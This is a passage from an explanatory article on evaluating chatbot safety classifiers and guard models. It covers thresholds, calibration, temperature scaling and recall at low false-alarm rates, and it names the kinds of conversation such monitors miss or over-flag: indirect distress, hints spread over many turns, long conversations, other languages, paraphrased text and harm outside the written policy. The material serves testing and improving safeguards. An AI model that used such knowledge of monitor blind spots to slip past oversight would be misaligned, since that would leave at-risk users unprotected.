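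The choice of λ matters even more when harm is rarer. At OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.15% for users with signs of suicidal planning, Qwen is better than OLMo only if one miss is worse than about 129 false alarms. That seems likely if the classifier triggers a helpline banner, but not if it triggers a call to the police, so a company may be right to use different classifiers, as well as different thresholds, for different actions.

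The formula treats all misses alike, whether the message was a vague remark or a plan to act that night. An operator with enough labelled cases can use a separate miss rate and cost for each level of severity.

### Comparing recall at the same false-alarm rate

The error rates in *Safety-Flag* come from each model's default decision. A model that flags too much by default might do well with a higher threshold. A fairer comparison sets thresholds so that every classifier flags the same share of harmless items, often 1%, and then measures each one's recall.

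Comparing classifiers at a low false-alarm rate can reverse their ranking by accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared models that explain before they classify with models that classify directly. Explaining first generally raised accuracy. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless items, a fine-tuned safety classifier detected 40.0% of harmful items when it classified directly and 13.8% when it explained first.

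Two further comparisons gave similar results. In an earlier study, Na found that LeanGuard, a small encoder, matched much larger reasoning guards on F1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. A later study of guards for text and images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), reports that a reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at the same false-alarm rate.

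The likely cause is that reasoning pushes scores to the extremes. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the model's estimated probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it generated its explanation. In the study of text and images, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. If a guard gives 150 of 1,000 harmless messages a score of almost exactly 1, an operator who wants only ten false alarms has to raise the threshold above 140 of those scores. Most of the harmful messages with scores near 1 then go unflagged as well. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each.

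Even LeanGuard, with a recall of 44.8%, misses more than half of the harmful items. If 0.15% of items were harmful, a classifier with that recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 6%. Benchmarks contain many deliberately difficult items, so recall on ordinary traffic may be higher.

A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on one set of harmless messages may give a different rate on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets thresholds for several monitors, including Llama Guard 3, so that each flags 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection. In the earlier example of a million users, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.6% would cut precision from 12% to about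 4%. An operator should set the threshold on its own traffic and recheck it when its users change.

The monitors in those tests also caught harmful requests more often when the chatbot refused them than when it answered them. A classifier is most needed for the harmful requests that the chatbot answers, so recall on those should be reported separately.

How often the classifier runs also matters. ResponseGuard, Na's non-reasoning guard for text and images, can check a reply after every sentence. At the threshold chosen for this use, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which few users would tolerate.

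### Whether a score of 90% means 90%

Operators may also want to read the score as a probability, for instance to decide which cases a person should see first. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). Confidence here refers to the decision, so a message with a harm score of 0.10 passes with 90% confidence.

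The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the decisions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 decisions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 80% of them right. It makes another 40 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 65% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 0% = 9%.

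Guard models tend to do worse than that. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them and found that none had an average ECE below 10%. The lowest averages were 14.4% on users' prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on chatbots' replies, for MD-Judge. Several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Hu found overconfidence in all six general models, with ECE between 12.6% and 36.8%.

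However, a low ECE does not prove that a classifier is safe. OLMo had the lowest ECE (12.7%) of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but the highest miss rate. Its ECE was 6.3% on harmless items and 31.0% on harmful ones, so its confidence was less reliable on the items where a mistake would leave someone at risk. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse, with 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones. Anyone who asks a vendor for calibration figures should ask for a separate figure for harmful items.

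### Repairing the confidence without changing the decisions

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a way to calibrate neural networks. It converts a score *s* into log-odds, divides by a number *T* called the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

new log-odds = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ *T*

The tester picks the *T* that makes the new probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. For Gemma, the best value in Hu's test was about 6.2, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.68, 0.60 into 0.52, and 0.40 into 0.48.

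Rescaling keeps all the scores on the same side of 0.5 and in the same order. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the same items as before, so Gemma still misses 7.5% of harmful items and flags 27.2% of harmless ones. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't change either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Na points out that rescaling therefore cannot close the gap between LeanGuard and the reasoning guard.

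Any other threshold has to be converted along with the scores. A threshold of 0.80, for example, becomes about 0.56. If Gemma's operator left it at 0.80 after scaling, a message that used to score 0.99 would no longer exceed it.

Temperature scaling works well when the examples used to choose *T* resemble the items the classifier will see. Hu chose *T* on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. Gemma's ECE dropped from 16.9% to 3.7%. Guo and colleagues assume such a match in their method.

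When Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on XSTest and used it on other benchmarks, much of the benefit disappeared. The original Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average over the other six prompt sets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. On chatbots' replies, MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. An operator who wants trustworthy probabilities has to label examples from its own product.

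### How rare harm changes the meaning of a score

Even perfect calibration on a balanced test set fails on real traffic. Odds make the correction simple, since they express a probability as the ratio of harmful to harmless items:

1. A calibrated score of 90% on the test set means odds of 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9 to 1.
2. Half the test items are harmful, so the odds before the classifier reads the text are 1 to 1. The text has multiplied them by 9.
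3. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the odds before reading are 0.0015 ÷ 0.9985, or about 1 to 666.
4. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 666, or about 1 to 74, which is a probability of about 1.3%.

Content with a score that indicated near-certain harm on the test set is therefore almost certainly harmless in real traffic. At this prevalence, a score of about 99.85% would correspond to an even chance of harm.

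*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example of this error from outside moderation. A detector averaged 95.5% precision on two pools of data in which most or all items were positive, but its precision was 18.3% on a third pool, where 10.5% of items were positive. The formula for precision, applied to the detector's error rates and the new prevalence, predicted 17.7%.

The 1.3% figure assumes that the same share of harmless messages scores around 90% in the test set and in a chatbot's traffic, which may not be true. Test sets contain many harmless messages that look dangerous, while much of a chatbot's traffic is ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or homework help. A smaller share of the chatbot's harmless messages would then get high scores, and the true probability would be above 1.3%. An operator can check this by having people label a sample of real messages that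 scored about 90%.

Corrected probabilities can also be used to set the threshold. Suppose a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging an item with probability *p* of harm then has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and passing it has an expected loss of λ*p*. Flagging has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + λ). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag anything with a probability above 9%. A message with a probability of 1.3% should be flagged only if a miss is at least 74 times as bad.

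### Leaving uncertain items to people

A classifier can abstain on the items it is least confident about and pass them to a person. The tester then measures the remaining error, the share of wrong decisions among the items the classifier decides itself.

At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier misjudges three of the ten invented messages from the start: the widow's scene (0.74), the question about warning signs (0.52) and the question about the dog (0.31). All three are among the five messages with scores closest to 0.5, so if a person reviews those five, the classifier makes no mistakes on the rest.

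Hu tested the same policy on the six general models:

| Model | Error with no review | Error after review of the least confident half | Share of all errors left in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 36% |

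For every model, reviewing the less confident half of the items leaves fewer errors in the other half than the 50% that random selection would leave. This halves Gemma's error but barely helps with OLMo, which is wrong on a quarter of the items it is most confident about. OLMo's low ECE does not reflect this problem. Temperature scaling can't fix it, because it doesn't change which items are in the less confident half.

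The usefulness of a confidence figure also depends on how it is obtained. Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and in a separate test checked how often five repeated answers agreed. The ratings were better calibrated than the letter probabilities for all six models, but the letter probabilities were better at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Agreement between repeated answers did worse than the letter probabilities for every model. An operator that uses confidence to choose cases for review should therefore prefer the letter probabilities if the model's supplier makes them available, which OpenAI does not do for gpt-5.4-mini.

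ResponseGuard did better than most of the general models, but on different benchmarks. When Na excluded the half of its predictions with the lowest confidence, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. ResponseGuard made more mistakes on images than on text, and its average confidence was also lower on images (83.5%, compared with 89.5% on text).

Nobody can review half the messages on a large chatbot, and the number reviewers can read depends on staffing. Remaining error is also a weak measure when harm is rare, since a system that flags nobody is wrong about only 0.15% of users. The more important measure is how many of the missed cases reach a reviewer. In the example of a million users, the classifier missed 150 people among the 988,665 it did not flag. If reviewers read the 10,000 unflagged cases with the lowest confidence, they would find all 150 if those people's scores were just below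 the threshold. They would find only one or two if the confidence scores for those 150 were no lower than for everybody else.

### Confident mistakes

Lek and colleagues measured such mistakes directly in tests of their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how probable a text is under the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They counted a wrong decision as an overconfident error if the guard's confidence was above 90%. LLaDA-Guard made few of these errors and had the lowest average ECE of the thirteen guards they compared, 8.75%. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but it had an ECE of 13.84% and a much higher rate of overconfident errors. A guard that classifies well can still be overconfident, so buyers have to check its calibration separately.

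ECE can hide confident errors because it averages over all decisions. Log loss shows them more clearly. The loss for each item is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so the loss is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *q* is 0.01. In Lek and colleagues' results, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but their average log losses are 1.69 and 0.50, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 is far more often confident and wrong.

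One reason for such errors is that guards react strongly to fragments. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts a tenth at a time, several guards jumped from a low score to near certainty as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared, whatever came after it. The prompt can also affect how a guard classifies the reply. The researchers attached the same 250 safe replies first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones, and instructed the guards to classify only the reply. With the unsafe prompts, Qwen3Guard labelled 42 percentage points more of the replies unsafe, WildGuard 31 points more, and LLaDA-Guard 6 points more. ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for replies, showed no increase. A chatbot guard with this fault could block a good answer to a suicidal user because of what the user wrote.

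Rerunning the classifier seldom reveals such errors. When Na had a reasoning guard generate several explanations for each input and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs.

Confidence is most useful when the difficulty is visible in the text, as with the widow's scene, which resembles both fiction and a real crisis. It is much less useful when the decisive information is missing. In the invented example, the question about the dog scored 0.31, which was low enough for the classifier to miss it but uncertain enough to send it for review. A classifier given only that sentence might reasonably score it 0.04, like the request for a soup recipe. The message would then fall in the confident half, and no reviewer would see it. That score would still be well calibrated if 96% of people who ask the question are planning a holiday. Finding the other 4% requires either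 information from outside the message, such as the rest of the conversation, or a person who reads some of the messages that the classifier scored confidently.

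## Kinds of conversation that classifiers misjudge

A classifier's mistakes tend to fall on the same kinds of conversation, and therefore on the same people. Suppose 1,000 people at risk each send ten messages that the classifier should flag, and it flags half of them. If its errors were independent, it would miss all ten messages from only about one person (1,000 × 0.5^10). But if it flags every message from the 500 people who write plainly and none from the 500 who write indirectly, recall by message is still 50%, and 500 people go unnoticed however often they write.

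An average error rate looks the same in both cases, so a tester has to measure each kind of conversation separately. These invented messages illustrate ten patterns worth testing:

| Pattern | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | I'm trans and I need help with a cover letter | False alarm |
| Recovery | Five years ago I wanted to die, and today I ran a marathon | False alarm |
| Therapy | My therapist asked when I last felt that angry | Either |
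| Indirect distress | They'd all manage fine without me | Miss |
| Exclusion without slurs | People like that shouldn't be renting on our street | Miss |
| Worry about someone else | My brother gave me his guitar and won't say why | Miss |
| Hints over many turns | Skipped lunch again, anyway, back to the essay | Miss |
| Language or dialect | Any of these messages in Yoruba | Either |
| Machine-written text | A chatbot's tidy rewrite of a distressed message | Miss |
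| Harm outside the policy | Two nights without sleep and I could drive forever | Miss |

People who deliberately evade a classifier raise its miss rate further, but nobody in these examples is trying to.

### Harmless talk that shares words with harm

Hateful text often names the group it attacks, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat the name alone as evidence of hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They also flagged too many replies that argue against hate, and too many slurs that groups have reclaimed.

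The versions in that audit are now old, but some newer guards show a similar pattern. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on English sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. The rates were 48.1% and 33.0% for MD-Judge, and 68.3% and 43.6% for Qwen3Guard. All six rates are high because the researchers used sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged, although the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

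These comparisons don't prove that the identity word caused the flag, since web sentences about transgender people may differ in other ways, such as containing more sexual vocabulary. A tester can isolate the cause with pairs of messages that differ in only one word. The request for a cover letter should get the same score whether the writer is trans, Muslim or left-handed. Recording differences in scores as well as in flags is useful, because a gap between two scores below the current threshold can lead to false alarms if the operator lowers the threshold.

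A self-harm classifier could make a related mistake by treating identity as a sign of distress. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that some chatbot replies linked a disclosed LGBTQIA+ identity with minority stress, past rejection and emotional vulnerability. When users said they were straight, the chatbots mostly treated this as irrelevant. The study did not test classifiers, but running the same pairs of messages through a classifier would show whether it makes this mistake.

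Recovery stories are harder to classify because they share most of their vocabulary with a crisis and differ in tense and outcome. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared two safeguards for mental-health chatbots, a language-model judge and rules that clinicians helped write. The judge raised false crisis alarms in 28.4% of cases on one check and the rules in 48.1%. These figures cover false crisis alarms in general, so the rate for recovery stories could be higher or lower.

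The judge also flagged 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. The model could evidently detect the resource, so the error came from how the judging task used that information. An operator who sees similar false alarms may reduce them more by splitting the task into factual questions than by changing the model.

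*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), however, counts past suicidal thoughts as a risk factor that a chatbot should acknowledge. The chatbot it tested did so in only 27% of first replies, compared with 85% when the user mentioned past self-injury. A classifier that ignores everything in the past tense would therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss some users at risk. A useful test pairs the marathon message with a version that ends "and lately it's been coming back". *CRADLE Bench* (2025) provides a starting set of social media posts, which psychologists and social workers labelled according to whether the crisis was past or ongoing.

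### Therapy conversations

Therapy combines several of these problems. Clients talk about anger, abuse and suicide as part of the session, while any harm may lie in calm but bad advice. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well moderation systems distinguish such talk from harmful counselling. They used 258 transcripts of counselling between people, taken from a collection in which 154 are rated high quality and 104 low quality. Counsellors in the high-quality sessions showed empathy and focused on the client's perspective, while those in the low-quality sessions mostly gave directives or potentially harmful advice.

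Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, using OpenAI's definitions. Both labelled the first 25, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (like alpha, kappa corrects agreement for chance). They then discussed the criteria and divided the rest, so most transcripts have only one person's label.

Kim and colleagues then ran OpenAI's omni-moderation, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3 five times on every transcript and took the majority verdict. The verdicts rarely changed between runs. Omni-moderation flagged 2% of the transcripts, ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 28%.

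About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell in its "Specialized Advice" category, which covers financial, medical and legal advice. Counsellors routinely offer guidance, so ordinary sessions get flagged under this category. Without it, Llama Guard would have flagged about 3% of the material, similar to the other two classifiers.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small Mistral model on expert-rated answers to mental-health questions. They report recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The false-alarm rates in the last column follow from the other two figures:

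| System | Recall | Balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.9% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| Omni-moderation | 8.6% | 52.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3% | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 51.4% | 58.2% | 35.0% |

The main failure was missed harm. Llama Guard had higher recall than omni-moderation, but it flagged harmless items almost as often as harmful ones, so it did little better than flagging a third of all items at random. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, but it still missed nearly half of the harmful items and would interrupt a third of the harmless ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that none of these systems is ready for mental-health use.

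The exact figures need caution. The paper reports that omni-moderation flagged 2% of items, but also that it flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones and 8.6% of the harmful ones, so the two sets of results must count different things. The paper also describes its reference labels first as OpenAI's six categories and later as whether a therapist's response was toxic or inappropriate. If the later description is right, some of the misses were outside the classifiers' policies, since a dismissive reply to a grieving client may fall under none of OpenAI's six categories.

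Operators who repeat the test should label the client's words and the counsellor's words separately. In one flagged conversation that Kim and colleagues print, a client describes pushing her sister in anger. A good classifier would pass her description but flag a counsellor who told her to do it again.

### Harm with no telltale word

A classifier trained mainly on explicit examples has little basis for flagging a statement like "They'd all manage fine without me", because none of its words is rare in harmless text and its meaning depends on an inference about the speaker. *Can large language models identify implicit suicidal ideation* presents more than 1,200 simulated cases of this kind. According to a summary by Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements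 but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

Newer models have narrowed this gap. Peart and colleagues also cite simulations by Wei and colleagues in which users hinted at suicide through cultural references. GPT-4o mini's replies mentioned the risk in 5.6% of cases, GPT-4o's in 8.3% and GPT-5's in 41.7%. These figures describe chatbots' replies, but a small classifier in front of the same chatbot may not have improved. The tester can find out by asking clinicians to rewrite each explicit test message as an indirect one with the same level of risk, and reporting the classifier's recall for each version.

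Hostility without slurs poses the same problem, as with the statement about disabled children that OLMo missed in *Safety-Flag*. All five services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The services also flag harmless speech by the same groups too often, so these groups suffer both errors. Testers can look for the cause by scoring hostile and friendly versions of one message, each with and without the group's name. If the score changes more with the name than with the hostility, the classifier relies too much on the name.

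Classifiers can easily miss worry about a third person because definitions of self-harm usually concern the person speaking. The message about the guitar, for example, contains no sign that the speaker is in danger. A classifier may also recognise the danger but attribute it to the speaker. A helpline banner would then still be useful, but a note on the account saying that the user is at risk would be false.

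Published tests provide little evidence of how often this happens. The simulated users in the study by Peart and colleagues describe their own troubles. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) uses real accounts of harm to others, rewritten so that the speaker intends the harm. A tester can do the reverse by rewriting messages from people at risk so that the speaker is a worried sister or friend. The test should record separately whether the system offers help and whether it correctly identifies who is at risk.

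### Hints spread over many turns

Classifiers can miss signs of distress that are spread across a conversation. A user's mention of skipping lunch means little by itself, but it deserves a response if the same user has also mentioned sleeping badly, avoiding friends, losing concentration and not seeing the point of their course. A classifier that scores each message alone cannot detect this pattern. Giving it the whole conversation makes detection possible, but it still has to find five short remarks among pages about unrelated topics such as pasta and essays.

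Peart and colleagues measured how spreading warning signs across a conversation affects chatbots' replies. With three mental-health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios involving signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario used the same 21 everyday messages and had two versions. One put all five signs in the last message, and the other introduced them one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two of the support workers set the minimum response for each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. Spreading out the signs led one of them to expect less in only one case.

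The researchers collected more than 7,400 conversations and used a language model to grade the final replies. The table gives the share that met the support workers' standard:

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

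The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 met it in only 3% of the spread-out conversations, even though it suggested support in 71%. The grader was a Claude model, which might raise doubts about the two Claude scores, but it agreed closely with a researcher who graded 80 replies without knowing which version they came from (weighted kappa of 0.93). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* likewise found that Claude was better than average at connecting signs across messages, but that all the chatbots tested still missed some.

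Showing a chatbot all of a user's messages together can help it respond to growing suicide risk, but can also make it see suicide risk where there is none. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao eight sequences of five messages in which suicide risk increased. Human raters judged whether each chatbot recommended suitable real-world help in time. The chatbots did so in 10 of 24 cases when they saw each message alone, 12 of 24 in an ordinary conversation, and 21 of 24 when the researchers put the user's messages so far into one prompt with an instruction to consider them all. On four other sequences, which showed severe distress but no suicidal intent, the combined prompt also increased the number of replies that wrongly identified suicide risk, from 7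 of 60 to 13 of 60.

ChatGPT did no worse in the ordinary conversation than with the combined prompt, while Doubao did far worse, a difference that the average obscures. Eight sequences are too few to rank the products, but they show that not all current models have this weakness.

Some systems built to use context do well at detection too. Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Sword Health, tested a small classifier that receives all previous turns and passes its flags to a reasoning model for confirmation. The system detected 92% of the simulated conversations that psychologists had labelled as containing risk. Its performance did not fall measurably in longer conversations, although only 47 of the 400 test conversations had 19 turns or more.

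However, the system often detected risk late. Recall by turn was only 57%, and in 21% of the risky conversations the first flag came two or more turns after the psychologists' first label. Some of that gap reflects disagreement among the psychologists, who often chose different turns. The system also flagged 15% of safe conversations. It never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm, so all of those false alarms must have concerned harm to others. An operator might reasonably trust its self-harm flags and add a further check to the rest.

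Delayed detection is a particular problem when the clearest sign comes at the end of a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on the first 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of Chinese group chats, and then on the full chats. The models recognised harmless chats early, but they recognised suicide attempts, the most serious class, only after seeing most of the conversation. Testers can cut their own conversations in the same way and report recall at each point.

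Accuracy also depends on the guard. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared guards on conversations written by people, measuring the probability that a guard scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, and the newer Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

The most direct test follows the design of Peart and colleagues, which compares conversations where the same signs appear in one message, are spread across several, or are absent. They also recommend including conversations with mild remarks that don't indicate a problem even when taken together, such as a mention of one late night. Without those, a classifier that flags anyone who is tired would get a perfect score.

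### Long conversations

Long conversations can weaken safeguards even when a single message clearly signals danger. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. OpenAI's example is that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

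The post also says that ChatGPT failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the content's severity. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds, but this helps only with content that scores just below them.

The best measurement of detection in long conversations comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thinking and some not, at points up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then acted as classifiers, judging whether suicidal thinking was present. F1 fell in every model family as the statements appeared later in the conversation, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns.

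Yet eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored the clinicians at 200 turns. A model can therefore get worse with length and still detect well, so an operator needs the absolute score as well as the trend. The content of the earlier conversation also contributed to the decline, and hostile attempts to mislead the model caused the largest drop. Repeating the instructions late in the therapy transcripts raised the median F1 by 0.12, almost back to its starting level, which makes it an easy fix for anyone who uses a prompted general model as a classifier.

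OpenAI has reported several improvements since its August post. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. The safety summaries it announced in May 2026 carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, similar to the combined prompt that worked well for Liu and colleagues. OpenAI reported that, with the May updates, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations.

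Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 after these updates and still got 3%. The results don't contradict each other, because the researchers accessed the model through OpenRouter, a third-party service for developers, without ChatGPT's system prompt, memory or classifiers. Their scenarios were also less severe than the acute crises that OpenAI had worked on. So the improvements may not reach companies that build on the bare model, or users whose distress is less acute.

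To test whether conversation length affects the classifier, a tester can place the same message at turn 1, turn 20 and turn 200. Some of the preceding conversations should be dull and others emotional, since their content may matter more than the number of turns.

### Languages and dialects

Classifiers learn mostly from English, so they have fewer examples of both real danger and harmless idiom in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages and cultures, every model family scored highest on the English version. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model reached an F1 of 97.26 in English, but an operator can infer little from that score about how the model handles the other languages.

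Average scores on multilingual tests can mislead too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its smallest guard scored 86.1 out of 100 on PolyGuardPrompts, a public multilingual test. But that test consists of translated English prompts, as does much of the guard's own multilingual data. Translated messages keep English ways of expressing despair, so they cannot show whether the guard recognizes despair as people in Lagos or Lima would express it. An average can also hide very low recall in one language.

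Chatbots aren't always safer in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million chatbot responses in ten languages. In 22 of the 61 model set-ups, harmful answers were easier to get in English than in languages with little training data. Severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme results. The study measured the chatbots' refusals, so it doesn't show that classifiers have closed the gap between languages, but it does mean testers shouldn't assume which language will be weakest.

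Dialect can cause classifiers to misjudge English messages. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work by Sap and colleagues, who found that typical features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate-speech labels than features of white-aligned English. If the people who label the training data misread a dialect, the classifier learns their mistake, and a test labeled by the same people will count that mistake as correct. Speakers of the dialect therefore have to write and label the test messages.

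Each language or dialect needs its own recall figure, and by the rule of three, supporting a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 harmful cases in each. A low false-alarm rate can be misleading, because a guard that handles a language poorly may flag almost nothing in it. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for guards, therefore highlights a low false-alarm rate only if the guard also catches at least half of the harmful items.

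### Machine-written text

A chatbot writes half of each conversation, and users can also paste in text that an AI has polished. A classifier trained on people's posts may depend on features that this text lacks, such as spelling mistakes, swearing and repetition.

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm detector on posts from two Reddit forums, one for people with suicidal thoughts and one for teenagers. The detector caught 96.0% of the harmful posts in its test set, but 69.9% after a language model paraphrased them. Its false-alarm rate stayed just under 2%.

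Zhang and Ren used an automatic similarity score to check that more than 98% of the paraphrases were close in meaning to the originals. But one of their printed examples scored 0.91 despite leaving out the sentence in which the writer says they feel alone. Part of the fall in recall may therefore come from lost information rather than machine style.

The detector did even worse on 20,000 items from real logs of an internal language-model service, which contained both prompts and replies. The published percentages correspond to 89 harmful items. Zhang and Ren then collected harmless items that the detector had wrongly flagged, added them to the training data as a third, neutral class, and retrained it:

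| Detector | Harmful items caught | Harmful items missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 57 | 74 |
| Retrained | 83 | 6 | 18 |

Retraining on the product's own traffic removed most errors of both kinds. The new training examples and the test came from the same logs, so the detector might improve less on other traffic. The test was also relatively easy, because the researchers kept only items on which all five annotators agreed.

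The original detector had learned to tell two forums apart, which is much easier than picking out self-harm messages from requests about software, cooking and other topics. A tester should find out what the harmless training examples were, then run the classifier on a sample of ordinary traffic and on machine-generated paraphrases of known harmful messages. A person has to check that each paraphrase is still harmful.

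### Harm outside the written policy

A classifier can apply its policy perfectly and still miss harm that the policy leaves out. Stranisci and colleagues ran their three guards on 257,210 sentences that no older filter had flagged. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's flags, while toxicity and the way text represents groups accounted for 75% of MD-Judge's. The guards differ partly because their developers set out to catch different things.

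Mental health safeguards usually miss serious conditions when the user doesn't talk about suicide. Laws in California and New York require companion chatbots to have safeguards for suicidal thinking and self-harm but, as Peart and colleagues point out, not for distress that emerges indirectly. Common Sense Media found that chatbots had improved considerably at handling explicit statements about suicide but still missed signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis. OpenAI's August 2025 post gives an example close to the last message in the table of patterns: a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. The company admitted that ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and reinforce the belief.

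Once a company adds a harm to its policy, progress can be fast. OpenAI extended its definitions to psychosis and mania, and by October 2025 its automated graders scored GPT-5 as 92% compliant on difficult conversations about mental health, up from 27% for the previous version. The score measures agreement with OpenAI's own rules, so it does not cover conditions those rules still omit.

When Kim and colleagues gave each moderation system the others' definitions of harm, they got no reliable results, and omni-moderation still applied only its fixed list of categories. An operator whose classifier has a fixed list needs a second classifier for any harm the list omits.

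Before testing, it helps to list what the policy excludes and have a clinician or child-safety specialist read the list. Each exclusion that matters needs its own test cases, labeled by the harm to the person. If the labels come from the classifier's own policy, the conversation with the sleepless driver is scored as a correct pass.

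## Verified facts compared with classifier guesses

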